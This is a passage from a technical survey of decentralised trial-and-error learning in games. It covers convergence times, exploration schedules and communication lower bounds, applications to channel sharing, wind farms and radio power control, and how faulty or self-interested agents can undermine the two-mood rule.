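How small ε must be depends on the number of profiles, M, and on the gap Δ in welfare between the best profile and the next best. Kiremitci and colleagues derive a limit for their one-bit method that also fits searches under the two-mood rule, because in both cases all n agents accept a profile with welfare W with probability ε^(n − W). They accept the best profile at least ε^(−Δ) times as often as any other. It therefore wins more than half of the searches if

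ε < M^(−1/Δ)

In the dilemma above, M is 4 and Δ is 0.7, so any ε below 0.14 is small enough. In the dilemma from Marden, Young and Pao's working paper, Δ is 1/3 and the limit is 1/64, or about 0.016. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 profiles, and if Δ is 0.5, ε has to be below one in a million. The limit is conservative because it is calculated as if every profile except the best were as good as the second best.

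Marden, Young and Pao require c to be at least n, the number of agents, but their comparison of trees holds whenever c exceeds n − W, where W is the highest welfare. For ten agents with a highest welfare of 8, c would only have to exceed 2.

For a fixed ε, however, the agents also have to stay at the best profile for longer than they take to find it. With 1,024 profiles and ε = 0.01, finding it takes up to about

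1,024 × 100² ≈ 10 million

rounds, since the ten agents hit upon the profile once in 1,024 rounds and then all accept it once in 10,000 tries. With c = 3, they would stay for only 100,000 rounds before someone experimented. With c = 5, they would stay for a billion. If Δ is small and ε has to be one in a million, a single search takes about 10¹⁵ rounds, and no choice of c changes that.

Bistritz and Leshem prove that a smaller c works in their channel-sharing game. It only has to exceed the total payoff that users give up at the best assignment, compared with each having its favourite channel to itself. If three users give up 0.3 in total, c = 1 is enough. At ε = 0.01, one or another of them experiments about every 33 rounds, compared with every 333,000 rounds for c = 3.

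Under the four-mood rule, content agents experiment with probability ε instead of ε^c, so the wait does not grow rapidly with the number of agents. However, when equilibria have similar potentials, the rule only weakly favours the better one unless ε is tiny. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 50 and 40, the potentials differ by only 0.02, so ε would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁰ for the hunters to spend ten times as long on stag as on hare. Equilibria last on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so the hunters would then need around 10¹⁰⁰ rounds to leave one.

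### Lowering exploration over time

A designer can start with a large ε and reduce it gradually, as Menon and Baras did with the two-mood rule. Taupin and colleagues state exactly how slowly ε has to fall, using a theorem from the study of simulated annealing. If εₖ is the exploration rate in round k, the probability of being at a state with the lowest stochastic potential tends to 1 if and only if the sum

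ε₁^Γ + ε₂^Γ + ε₃^Γ + …

is infinite. Here Γ is the largest resistance that agents have to overcome to escape from a state, or a group of states, that does not contain a best one.

Under the two-mood rule, every profile has an exit resistance of c, so Γ = c and ε can fall no faster than roughly k^(−1/c). At that rate, a content agent experiments in round k with probability 1/k, so experiments never stop, as with the fading schedule for safe experimentation dynamics.

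If ε = k^(−1/c) in round k, then with c = 2, ε falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and to 0.001 after a million. With c = 10, it is still about 0.13 after a billion rounds. Under the four-mood rule, leaving an inferior equilibrium has resistance 2 for any number of agents, so ε can fall like k^(−1/2) whatever the group size.

Taupin and colleagues also cite a result that, under the best possible schedule for a run of N rounds, the probability of not ending at a best state shrinks like N^(−α). Here α is the smallest ratio, across the inferior states, of a state's potential above the minimum to the resistance to leaving that state. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 2, α is 0.7/2 = 0.35, so cutting the probability of failure to a tenth takes about 700 times as many rounds. For ten agents with c = 10 and a welfare gap of 0.5, α is 0.05, and the same improvement takes 10²⁰ times as many rounds.

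Taupin and colleagues concede that this is slow. They suggest that reducing ε by a constant factor each round may work better in practice, although the agents could then get stuck. Ramesh and colleagues used such a schedule in their two-agent simulation. The annealing theorem does not cover RITEL, the version of the four-mood rule for random payoffs.

### Limits that hold for every rule

Better parameters cannot remove all of the delay. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, counted the bits that players must exchange to find an equilibrium. Their players know their own payoff functions and see everyone's actions, which is more information than agents have when they see only their own payoffs. Even so, for n players with two actions each, finding a pure equilibrium or establishing that none exists can take 2ⁿ bits. Each player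 conveys one bit per round through its choice of action, so this takes at least 2ⁿ/n rounds, or about 36 million for 30 players and 2 × 10¹³ for 50.

The proof splits the players into two groups, each with a private list of action profiles. If the current profile is on a group's list, everyone in that group gets 2. If it isn't, two members of the group play matching pennies for a payoff of 1, so one of them always wants to switch. A profile is therefore an equilibrium only if it is on both lists. By a standard theorem, two parties must, in the worst case, exchange as many bits as there are possible entries, here 2ⁿ, to establish whether their lists overlap. Finding the highest welfare in this game is just as hard, because only a profile on both lists gives every player 2.

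This is a worst case, and a game built from two arbitrary lists has far less structure than a road network or a wind farm. But some structured games are also hard. Hart and Mansour prove a lower bound that grows like 2^(n/2) for games in which every sequence of improving switches ends at an equilibrium, if players have at least four actions. They also prove exponential bounds for mixed equilibria and for the average over games drawn from a suitable distribution. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* extends the lower bounds to approximate equilibria.

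Correlated equilibria, in which players condition their actions on signals, are much easier to reach. Hart and Mansour show that the communication they require grows only polynomially with the number of players, n. For approximate correlated equilibria, Talebi cites a bound proportional to n · log n when the number of actions and the accuracy are fixed. A designer with many agents and little time may therefore do better aiming for a correlated equilibrium.

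### A bound on the loss when users share channels

In special games, agents can do much better than the worst case. One example is channel sharing. In the k-th repetition of Bistritz and Leshem's algorithm, Game of Thrones, the phases for estimating payoffs, playing the two-mood rule and using the result last

L₁ · k^δ, L₂ · k^δ and L₃ · 2ᵏ

rounds, where the designer may choose any positive L₁, L₂, L₃ and δ. Regret is the total payoff that the users lose compared with always using the best assignment. For N users and a highest average payoff of μ, the expected regret after T rounds is at most

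4μ · (L₁ + L₂) · N · [log₂(T/L₃ + 2)]^(1+δ)

if ε is small enough and T large enough. Take three users, payoffs of at most 1, phases with L₁ = L₂ = L₃ = 1,000, and δ = 0.1. The bound is about 300,000 after a million rounds and about 645,000 after a billion. A run that is a thousand times longer therefore roughly doubles the loss. No algorithm can make the regret grow more slowly than log T, because that is already the limit for a single user who has to learn which channel is best.

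The estimates in the first phase only need to be accurate enough to identify the best assignment. If that assignment beats the next best by 0.3 in total, three users will identify it when each estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. When three users pick at random among three channels, each has a given channel to itself in about 15% of rounds, so it gets a usable sample of that channel about once every seven rounds.

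The condition that T be large enough does not specify how large. The second phase must be long enough for the users to find the best assignment and for early mistakes to average out. The factor k^δ ensures that the phases eventually become long enough, even if the designer knows nothing about the game. With δ = 0.1, however, the second phase does not double in length until repetition 1,024, and the third phase of that repetition would last more than 10³⁰⁰ rounds. Users also pool their counts from the most recent half of the repetitions, which helps, but in practice the designer has to make L₂ large enough from the start. If the designer knows T in advance, a single long repetition gives, with high probability, a loss that does not grow with T.

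*PPA-Game* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to agents that share a resource instead of blocking one another. The agents represent video creators on platforms such as YouTube, who choose which topic to cover. Each topic attracts a fixed amount of attention, and the creators who choose it split that attention in proportion to their quality. If a topic is worth 0.9 and two creators with qualities of 1 and 0.5 choose it, they get 0.6 and 0.3.

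The creators pursue their own payoffs, so the target is an equilibrium. The learning phase draws on Pradelski and Young's four-mood rule. Xu and colleagues prove that each creator's regret grows at most like (log T)^(1+η) for any η > 0. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium, but only one of 20 million randomly generated games with 10 to 100 creators and as many topics lacked one. The experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show whether real creators would behave this way.

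### What one bit changes

Agents under the two-mood rule have to signal discontent by changing one another's payoffs, which is slow and works only in interdependent games. Kiremitci and colleagues summarise another 2013 algorithm, by Menon and Baras, in which agents use a single bit to tell one another directly whether they are content. The game then no longer has to be interdependent, as long as some combination of payoff effects and messages connects the agents. The guarantee again holds only in the limit, and requires ε to fall at a suitable rate.

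In the method of Kiremitci and colleagues, agents count signals during a random phase and then commit to an action. They try a new random profile in every round of that phase, so they never wait at a poor one for somebody to experiment. Bistritz and Leshem's users also count and then commit, but because they exchange no messages, they have to stay at a profile for a while so that each can identify its own part in it.

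Kiremitci and colleagues give an explicit formula for the length of the random phase in terms of the number of profiles, the welfare gap, ε and the horizon T. For the prisoner's dilemma with T equal to a billion, the formula gives about 130,000 rounds at the most favourable ε, roughly 0.04. A few hundred rounds would nearly always be enough, because both agents send a 1 in about 6% of rounds, and agent 1 has played A in 86% of those.

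The formula is not a practical guide for large groups. With ten agents, two actions each, a best welfare of 8 and a gap of 0.5, it gives at least 10³⁸ rounds. The regret still grows only logarithmically with T, but the constant multiplying the logarithm is enormous.

In Kiremitci and colleagues' ten-agent simulation, the original two-mood rule hardly ever played the best profile, even with the best ε they found between 0.00001 and 0.5. Its average welfare was still only about 11% below the optimum, which may be acceptable to a designer who doesn't need the best profile.

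The one-bit method needs a unique best profile. The penalty game has two, so each agent's counts for a and c would be nearly equal, and one agent might commit to a while the other commits to c. Agents that can see one another's actions can avoid this by counting whole profiles instead. They can also find the best pure equilibrium if each sends a 1 only when its own action is a best reply.

### Wind farms and radio links

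On a wind farm, a change at one turbine takes time to reach the turbines behind it. If each round lasts five minutes to allow for this, 5,000 rounds take 17 days and 500,000 take nearly five years. The wind will not stay the same for that long. Marden, Ruben and Pao applied a related method to wind farms in 2013. According to Kiremitci and colleagues, the turbines in that method experiment at random and learn the farm's total power through communication. They are therefore playing a team game and do not need moods. The method's guarantee covers a finite set of control settings and constant wind.

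Radio links are a better fit, because a round can last a fraction of a second. In Rose, Perlaza and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning*, pairs of transmitters and receivers share a set of channels. Each transmitter chooses one channel and one power level, and its receiver can decode the signal only if it is strong enough compared with noise and interference. The aim is to connect as many pairs as possible with as little total power as possible. The transmitters use the four-mood rule, and each has the payoff

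[ (P − p)/P + β · s ] / (1 + β)

where p is its power, P the highest power it can use, and s is 1 if the signal is strong enough and 0 otherwise. The receiver sends s back as a single bit, so the competing pairs still exchange nothing. The total of all the power terms can never exceed the number of pairs. If β is larger than that number, connecting one more pair is worth more than any saving in power. Rose and colleagues prove that the rule then favours equilibria that connect as many pairs as possible. If every pair can reach the required strength on every channel and there are at least as many channels as pairs, the rule also finds the lowest total power.

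Rose and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with four pairs, five channels, eight power levels and ε = 0.02. On average, all four pairs were connected after about 600 rounds and used the lowest total power after about 2,200. Their approximate formula for the time to reach an equilibrium gives between 1,500 and 5,600 rounds when the gains from switching are small. The time is proportional to the number of actions and to ε^(−(1+G)), where agents accept an improvement with probability ε^G and G is at most 0.2 here.

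The same approximation implies that four pairs at an equilibrium disrupt it about once in 2,300 rounds, roughly as often as they find one. Halving ε makes an equilibrium last four times as long, but finding one can then take up to 2.3 times as long. Rose and colleagues point out that the configurations the pairs use before they reach the optimum are only slightly inefficient, but concede that 2,200 rounds may still be too many for some networks.

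They derived these formulas for a simplified case in which every interfering signal arrives at half strength, then tested them over ten million rounds on a more realistic model of fading signals. The formulas still accurately predicted the share of time spent at an equilibrium. Taupin and colleagues have since applied their improved four-mood rule to channel assignment in wireless networks whose radios form clusters. The tests by Rose and colleagues, Bistritz and Leshem, and Xu and colleagues were all computer simulations. Ramesh and colleagues also simulated the traffic at their motorway ramps, but used real traffic demand.

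## Checking what happens when one agent does not follow the rule

An engineer can install the two-mood rule on 100 wind turbines, but some may not follow it. If each turbine independently has a 1% chance of being faulty at any moment, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. An owner might also alter the software to earn more. The theorem that the rule finds the highest total payoff assumes that every agent follows it, so Shah and Marden worked out what changes when one does not.

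The two kinds of faulty agent come from earlier work. A confused agent picks a random action every round, and a stubborn agent always plays the same action. Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019) showed in *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games* that a single agent of either kind can change the long-run behaviour of a whole population.

### One faulty agent

Shah and Marden's main example is their prisoner's dilemma.

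| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both agents follow the rule, they spend most of their time at (A, A) when ε is small. If agent 2 is confused, agent 1's payoff keeps changing. Agent 1 occasionally becomes content, but agent 2 usually picks its other action within a couple of rounds, and agent 1 becomes discontent again.

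The same happens in larger groups. Discontent spreads to everyone through interdependence, and the confused agent keeps it from ending. As ε goes to zero, all the working agents are discontent nearly all the time, and every profile comes up equally often. In the dilemma, welfare then averages 0.75 instead of 1. Ten agents with two actions each would play their best profile once in 1,024 rounds on average.

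An agent that does not follow the rule can lower welfare even if it always plays its part of the best profile. If agent 1 always plays A, agent 2 chooses between a payoff of 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B as if it were alone, and it accepts 0.8 more readily. At ε = 0.01, the pair spends about three times as long at (A, B) as at (A, A), and as ε goes to zero, (A, B) takes up nearly all the time. Welfare at (A, B) is 0.8, and agent 1 gets nothing.

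A designer might accept this, since 0.8 is the most the working agent could get. But Shah and Marden show with three agents that the working agents can also miss their own best total. The table gives the payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3 when agent 3 plays B.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

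The best profile is (A, B, B), with a welfare of 1. If agent 3 plays A, no profile has a welfare above 0.2. The game is interdependent, but agent 2 can change agent 1's payoff only when agent 3 plays A.

If agent 3 gets stuck on B, agent 1 receives 0 from A and 0.1 from B whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 can no longer make agent 1 discontent, so the remaining two agents are no longer interdependent. Agent 1 settles on B, and agent 2's best choice is then B, which gives it 0.1. Together, the two working agents get 0.2 instead of 0.9.

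This outcome dominates only when ε is very small, because payoffs of 0 and 0.1 are so close. At ε = 0.01, agent 1 plays B only about 60% of the time. Even then, its choice does not depend on the 0.9 that agent 2 could earn.

### Why no rule can handle every fault

Shah and Marden prove that no other completely uncoupled rule would solve the problem in every interdependent game. In the case of a confused agent, this is because agent 2 picks at random and so plays A in half of all rounds, which means the pair can be at (A, A) in at most half of them. Shah and Marden also note that in some games no such rule achieves the best average payoff of the working agents, so aiming for that instead would not help.

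To study a stubborn agent, they compare the three-agent game with a copy in which the payoffs at (A, B, B) are 0, 0 and 0.1. The copy is also interdependent. If agent 3 always plays B, agent 1 should play A in the original game, where agent 2 can earn 0.9. In the copy, agent 1 should play B, since (B, B, B) is best for agents 1 and 2 and no profile has higher welfare.

Agent 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games, so it cannot tell them apart and plays A equally often in each. In at least one of the games, the agents therefore miss the best profile at least half the time. Marden, Young and Pao used the same reasoning for a game that was not interdependent to begin with, whereas both games here are interdependent until agent 3 gets stuck.

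### An agent that wants more for itself

A self-interested agent can bias the outcome by changing one number. Shah and Marden use a slightly more general version of the two-mood rule, in which an agent accepts a payoff u with probability

ε^(b(1−u))

where b is at most 1. The original rule has b = 1. If one agent uses b′ while the others use b, the stochastically stable profiles are those that maximise

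(sum of the other agents' payoffs) + (b′/b) · (its own payoff)

Suppose agent 2 uses b = 1/2 and agent 1 switches to b′ = 1. Agent 1's payoff now counts double, so the weighted sum of payoffs is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 at (A, A) and 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at (B, A). The pair therefore ends up at (B, A), where agent 1 gets 0.8 and agent 2 gets 0.

Agent 1 gains this influence by being choosier. At ε = 0.01, it used to be about twice as likely to accept a payoff of 0.8 as one of 0.5. With b′ = 1, it accepts both less often, but is four times as likely to accept 0.8 as 0.5. In rounds where both agents accept at once, agent 1's average payoff rises from about 0.42 to 0.59, and agent 2's falls to about 0.27.

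Setting b = 1 for everyone doesn't prevent this, because an agent can ignore the limit. If agent 1 uses b′ = 2 against a partner with b = 1, entering (B, A) has a resistance of 1.4 and entering (A, A) has a resistance of 1.5, so the pair again ends up at (B, A).

An agent can guarantee itself more by switching to a different rule. Shah and Marden's utility-maximising rule also has two moods, but a content agent never experiments. In each round it becomes discontent with probability ε^Φ(u), even if its payoff u has not changed. A discontent agent accepts a payoff u with probability ε^Ψ(u). Φ rises with u and Ψ falls, so the agent quickly abandons low payoffs and holds on to high ones.

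In the dilemma, Shah and Marden use

Φ(u) = 2 / (1 + e^(7−10u)) and Ψ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(10u−7))

At ε = 0.01, agent 1 then gives up a payoff of 0.5 after about three rounds on average, but keeps a payoff of 0.8 for about 840 rounds. Whenever it gives up, its random actions disrupt its partner's play and the search starts again. Searches take several hundred rounds at this ε because agent 2 accepts a payoff of 0 only 1% of the time. For small enough ε, the pair plays (B, A) nearly all the time.

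This works in every interdependent game. Compared with the state in which everyone is discontent, a profile's stochastic potential is higher by

(resistance for the others to accept it) + Ψ(u) − Φ(u)

where u is the deviating agent's payoff there. For n agents, the first term is at most n − 1. The deviating agent chooses the functions so that Φ − Ψ is above n − 1 at its highest payoff and below 0 at every lower payoff it can receive. Only its favourite profiles then have a lower potential than the all-discontent state. To choose the functions, it needs to know the number of agents, its highest payoff and the smallest gap between its payoffs.

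### Running the rule on distorted payoffs

Shah and Marden prove that if a completely uncoupled rule leads to the highest welfare in every interdependent game, then in at least one such game an agent gains by switching to another completely uncoupled rule. A better rule therefore cannot remove the incentive to deviate without giving up that welfare guarantee.

The proof applies the rule's guarantee to a modified game. Agent 1 follows the rule but first replaces each payoff it receives with a different number. Agent 2 sees only its own payoffs, so play proceeds exactly as it would in a game where agent 1's payoffs really were those numbers. If larger payoffs are always replaced with larger numbers, different payoffs stay different, so the new game is also interdependent. The rule must therefore find the profile with the highest total payoff in the new game.

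| Profile | Agent 1's payoff | Number agent 1 uses | Agent 2's payoff | Total the rule maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| (A, B) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| (B, A) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| (B, B) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The rule leads to (B, A), and agent 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. If agent 2 distorts its payoffs in the same way, (A, B) and (B, A) tie for the highest total. Under the two-mood rule, the agents then split their time between these profiles and average 0.4 each. Distorting payoffs is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by distorting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both distort than if neither does.

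A faulty sensor can have the same effect. If agent 2's sensor shows only half its true payoff, the measured totals are 0.75 at (A, A) and 0.8 at (B, A), so agent 2 ends up with nothing.

Users of learning software face a similar temptation even when the agents see one another's actions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who tell their own learning agents their costs or values. In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit, and their agents choose how much to produce. If both firms report honestly, each earns 1/36. If only one firm reports a cost of 3/8, it earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent responds by producing less. If both firms manipulate their agents, they end up reporting 2/5 and earning 1/50 each. But in another of the paper's games, manipulation leaves both users better off.

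### What the theorems leave open

Shah and Marden's result on incentives matters less if one engineer controls every agent, since agents such as turbines have no interests of their own. The result on faults still applies. Both results concern rules that have to work in every interdependent game, so they might not apply to a rule designed for a narrower class of games.

In a team game, the profile with the highest welfare gives every agent its highest payoff, so nobody gains by steering the group elsewhere. A stubborn agent is also less harmful with only two agents. In the climbing game, a partner that follows the two-mood rule settles on the best reply, so the pair gets 11, 7 or 5, depending on whether agent 1 is stuck on a, b or c. A confused agent would still keep its partner from settling.

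*Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2020) considers another special class, matching markets, in which agents compete for partners and learn from experience which partners suit them. If all the partners rank the agents in the same order, an agent's total gain from leaving the prescribed rule grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, so its average gain per round goes to zero. For matching markets more generally, *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024) proves that simple trial and error leads to a stable matching, but that agents who can model the others' behaviour can steer play towards the stable matching that is best for their own side.

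More information also helps, because it lets agents detect and punish a deviation. In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024) measure the incentive to deviate with the rationality ratio, the highest long-run payoff an agent can get by abandoning a rule divided by its payoff from following it. For fictitious play, this ratio has no upper limit across games.

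Bajaj and colleagues repair fictitious play for two agents who see each other's actions and payoffs. The agents first try every action profile in a fixed order, so both learn the whole payoff table. Each can then calculate what the other should do next. If the other does something else, the agent permanently switches to the strategy that holds the other's payoff as low as possible. An agent gains nothing by deviating as long as this punishment leaves it no better off than following the rule.

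If agents see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs, then in some games no rule keeps the ratio below any fixed limit. Bajaj and colleagues note that zero-sum and common interest games may be exceptions, because in those games an agent can infer something about the other's payoff from its own.

Shah and Marden suggest that communication may make rules robust, but messages can fail too. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) proves that losing a single link in a potential game can make the result of best replies arbitrarily bad, even if the agent whose action goes unseen hardly affects the other's payoff. Using log-linear learning instead of best replies doesn't fix this.

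In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents check each message against copies relayed by their neighbours. If the network has enough redundant links, they learn the same policies as they would without an attack. This protects against tampering with messages, but not against an agent that misbehaves.

A designer can also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Beyond Equilibria* (2009) studies repeated auctions in which some bidders learn from experience and others may do anything except bid more than an item is worth to them. If the auction's method of choosing winners always achieves at least 1/c of the highest possible welfare, average welfare over many rounds is at least about 1/(c + 1) of the highest welfare the learning bidders could have had. *Improved Social Welfare Bounds for GSP at Equilibrium* (2010) gives a similar bound for generalised second-price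 auctions, with a factor of about 3.16, which also holds when some bidders are irrational.

### Mixed populations of learners

Groups can also contain agents that all learn sensibly but differently. In *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023), two opponents' play converges in zero-sum games even if they use different learning rates and methods and only one sees the other's actions.

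Testing only identical agents can miss cases where miscoordination is stable. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) models large populations whose members choose by a softmax rule. If everyone has the same noise level, miscoordination is stable only when that level is implausibly high. But it can be stable if 55% of the agents have a moderate noise level of 0.55 and the rest have almost none (0.01).

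Differences between agents can also improve outcomes. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), 1,000 pairs of agents with equal learning rates learned to play a repeated game in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff. After 1,240 steps, 98.9% of pairs cooperated less than 5% of the time. In populations, however, cooperation was more likely when learning rates varied more. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) finds that one learner whose objective also includes fairness is usually enough to make both players better off in the end.

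An agent that knows how the others learn can exploit them. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) considers an opponent whose algorithm does nearly as well as its best fixed action in hindsight. Under mild conditions, a player can always earn about as much as if it had announced its strategy first and the opponent had then chosen its best reply. Against several popular algorithms, it can earn more in some games. In the narrow-aisle game, if one robot always drives fast, a no-regret learner learns to drive carefully, and the fast robot earns 7 while the learner earns 2. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) treat the Q-learners' estimates as the state of a system that a sophisticated agent can control, and calculate how much that agent can gain.

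Whether a deviation is harmful depends on whose welfare counts. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, model N sellers whose pricing programs sustain high prices by threatening to retaliate. Prices range from 0, the competitive level, to 1. If a seller with at most the median profit switches to a simple learning rule with the same hindsight guarantee, the average market price falls to at most about

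(1 + ln N) / N

This is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. The sellers lose and their customers gain. But if the remaining programs can detect who has switched and adapt, prices can stay high regardless of the number of sellers.

### Tests to run before trusting a rule

A designer with a simulator can check most of these weaknesses before installing a rule:

1. Fix each agent on each of its actions in turn, let the others learn, and compare their total payoff with the most they could get against that action. If the payoff table is known, also check whether the remaining agents are still interdependent.
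2. Make one agent act at random and record how often the others are discontent and how far welfare falls.
3. Let one agent use a larger b or distorted payoffs, then calculate its rationality ratio. A ratio of 1 in these trials does not prove that no other deviation would pay.
4. Give the agents slightly different exploration rates and learning rates, and scale one agent's payoff readings up or down to imitate a badly calibrated meter.
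5. Repeat each test at the exploration rate and run length planned for the real system, because a fault that dominates as ε goes to zero may have little effect at ε = 0.01, and the reverse is also possible.
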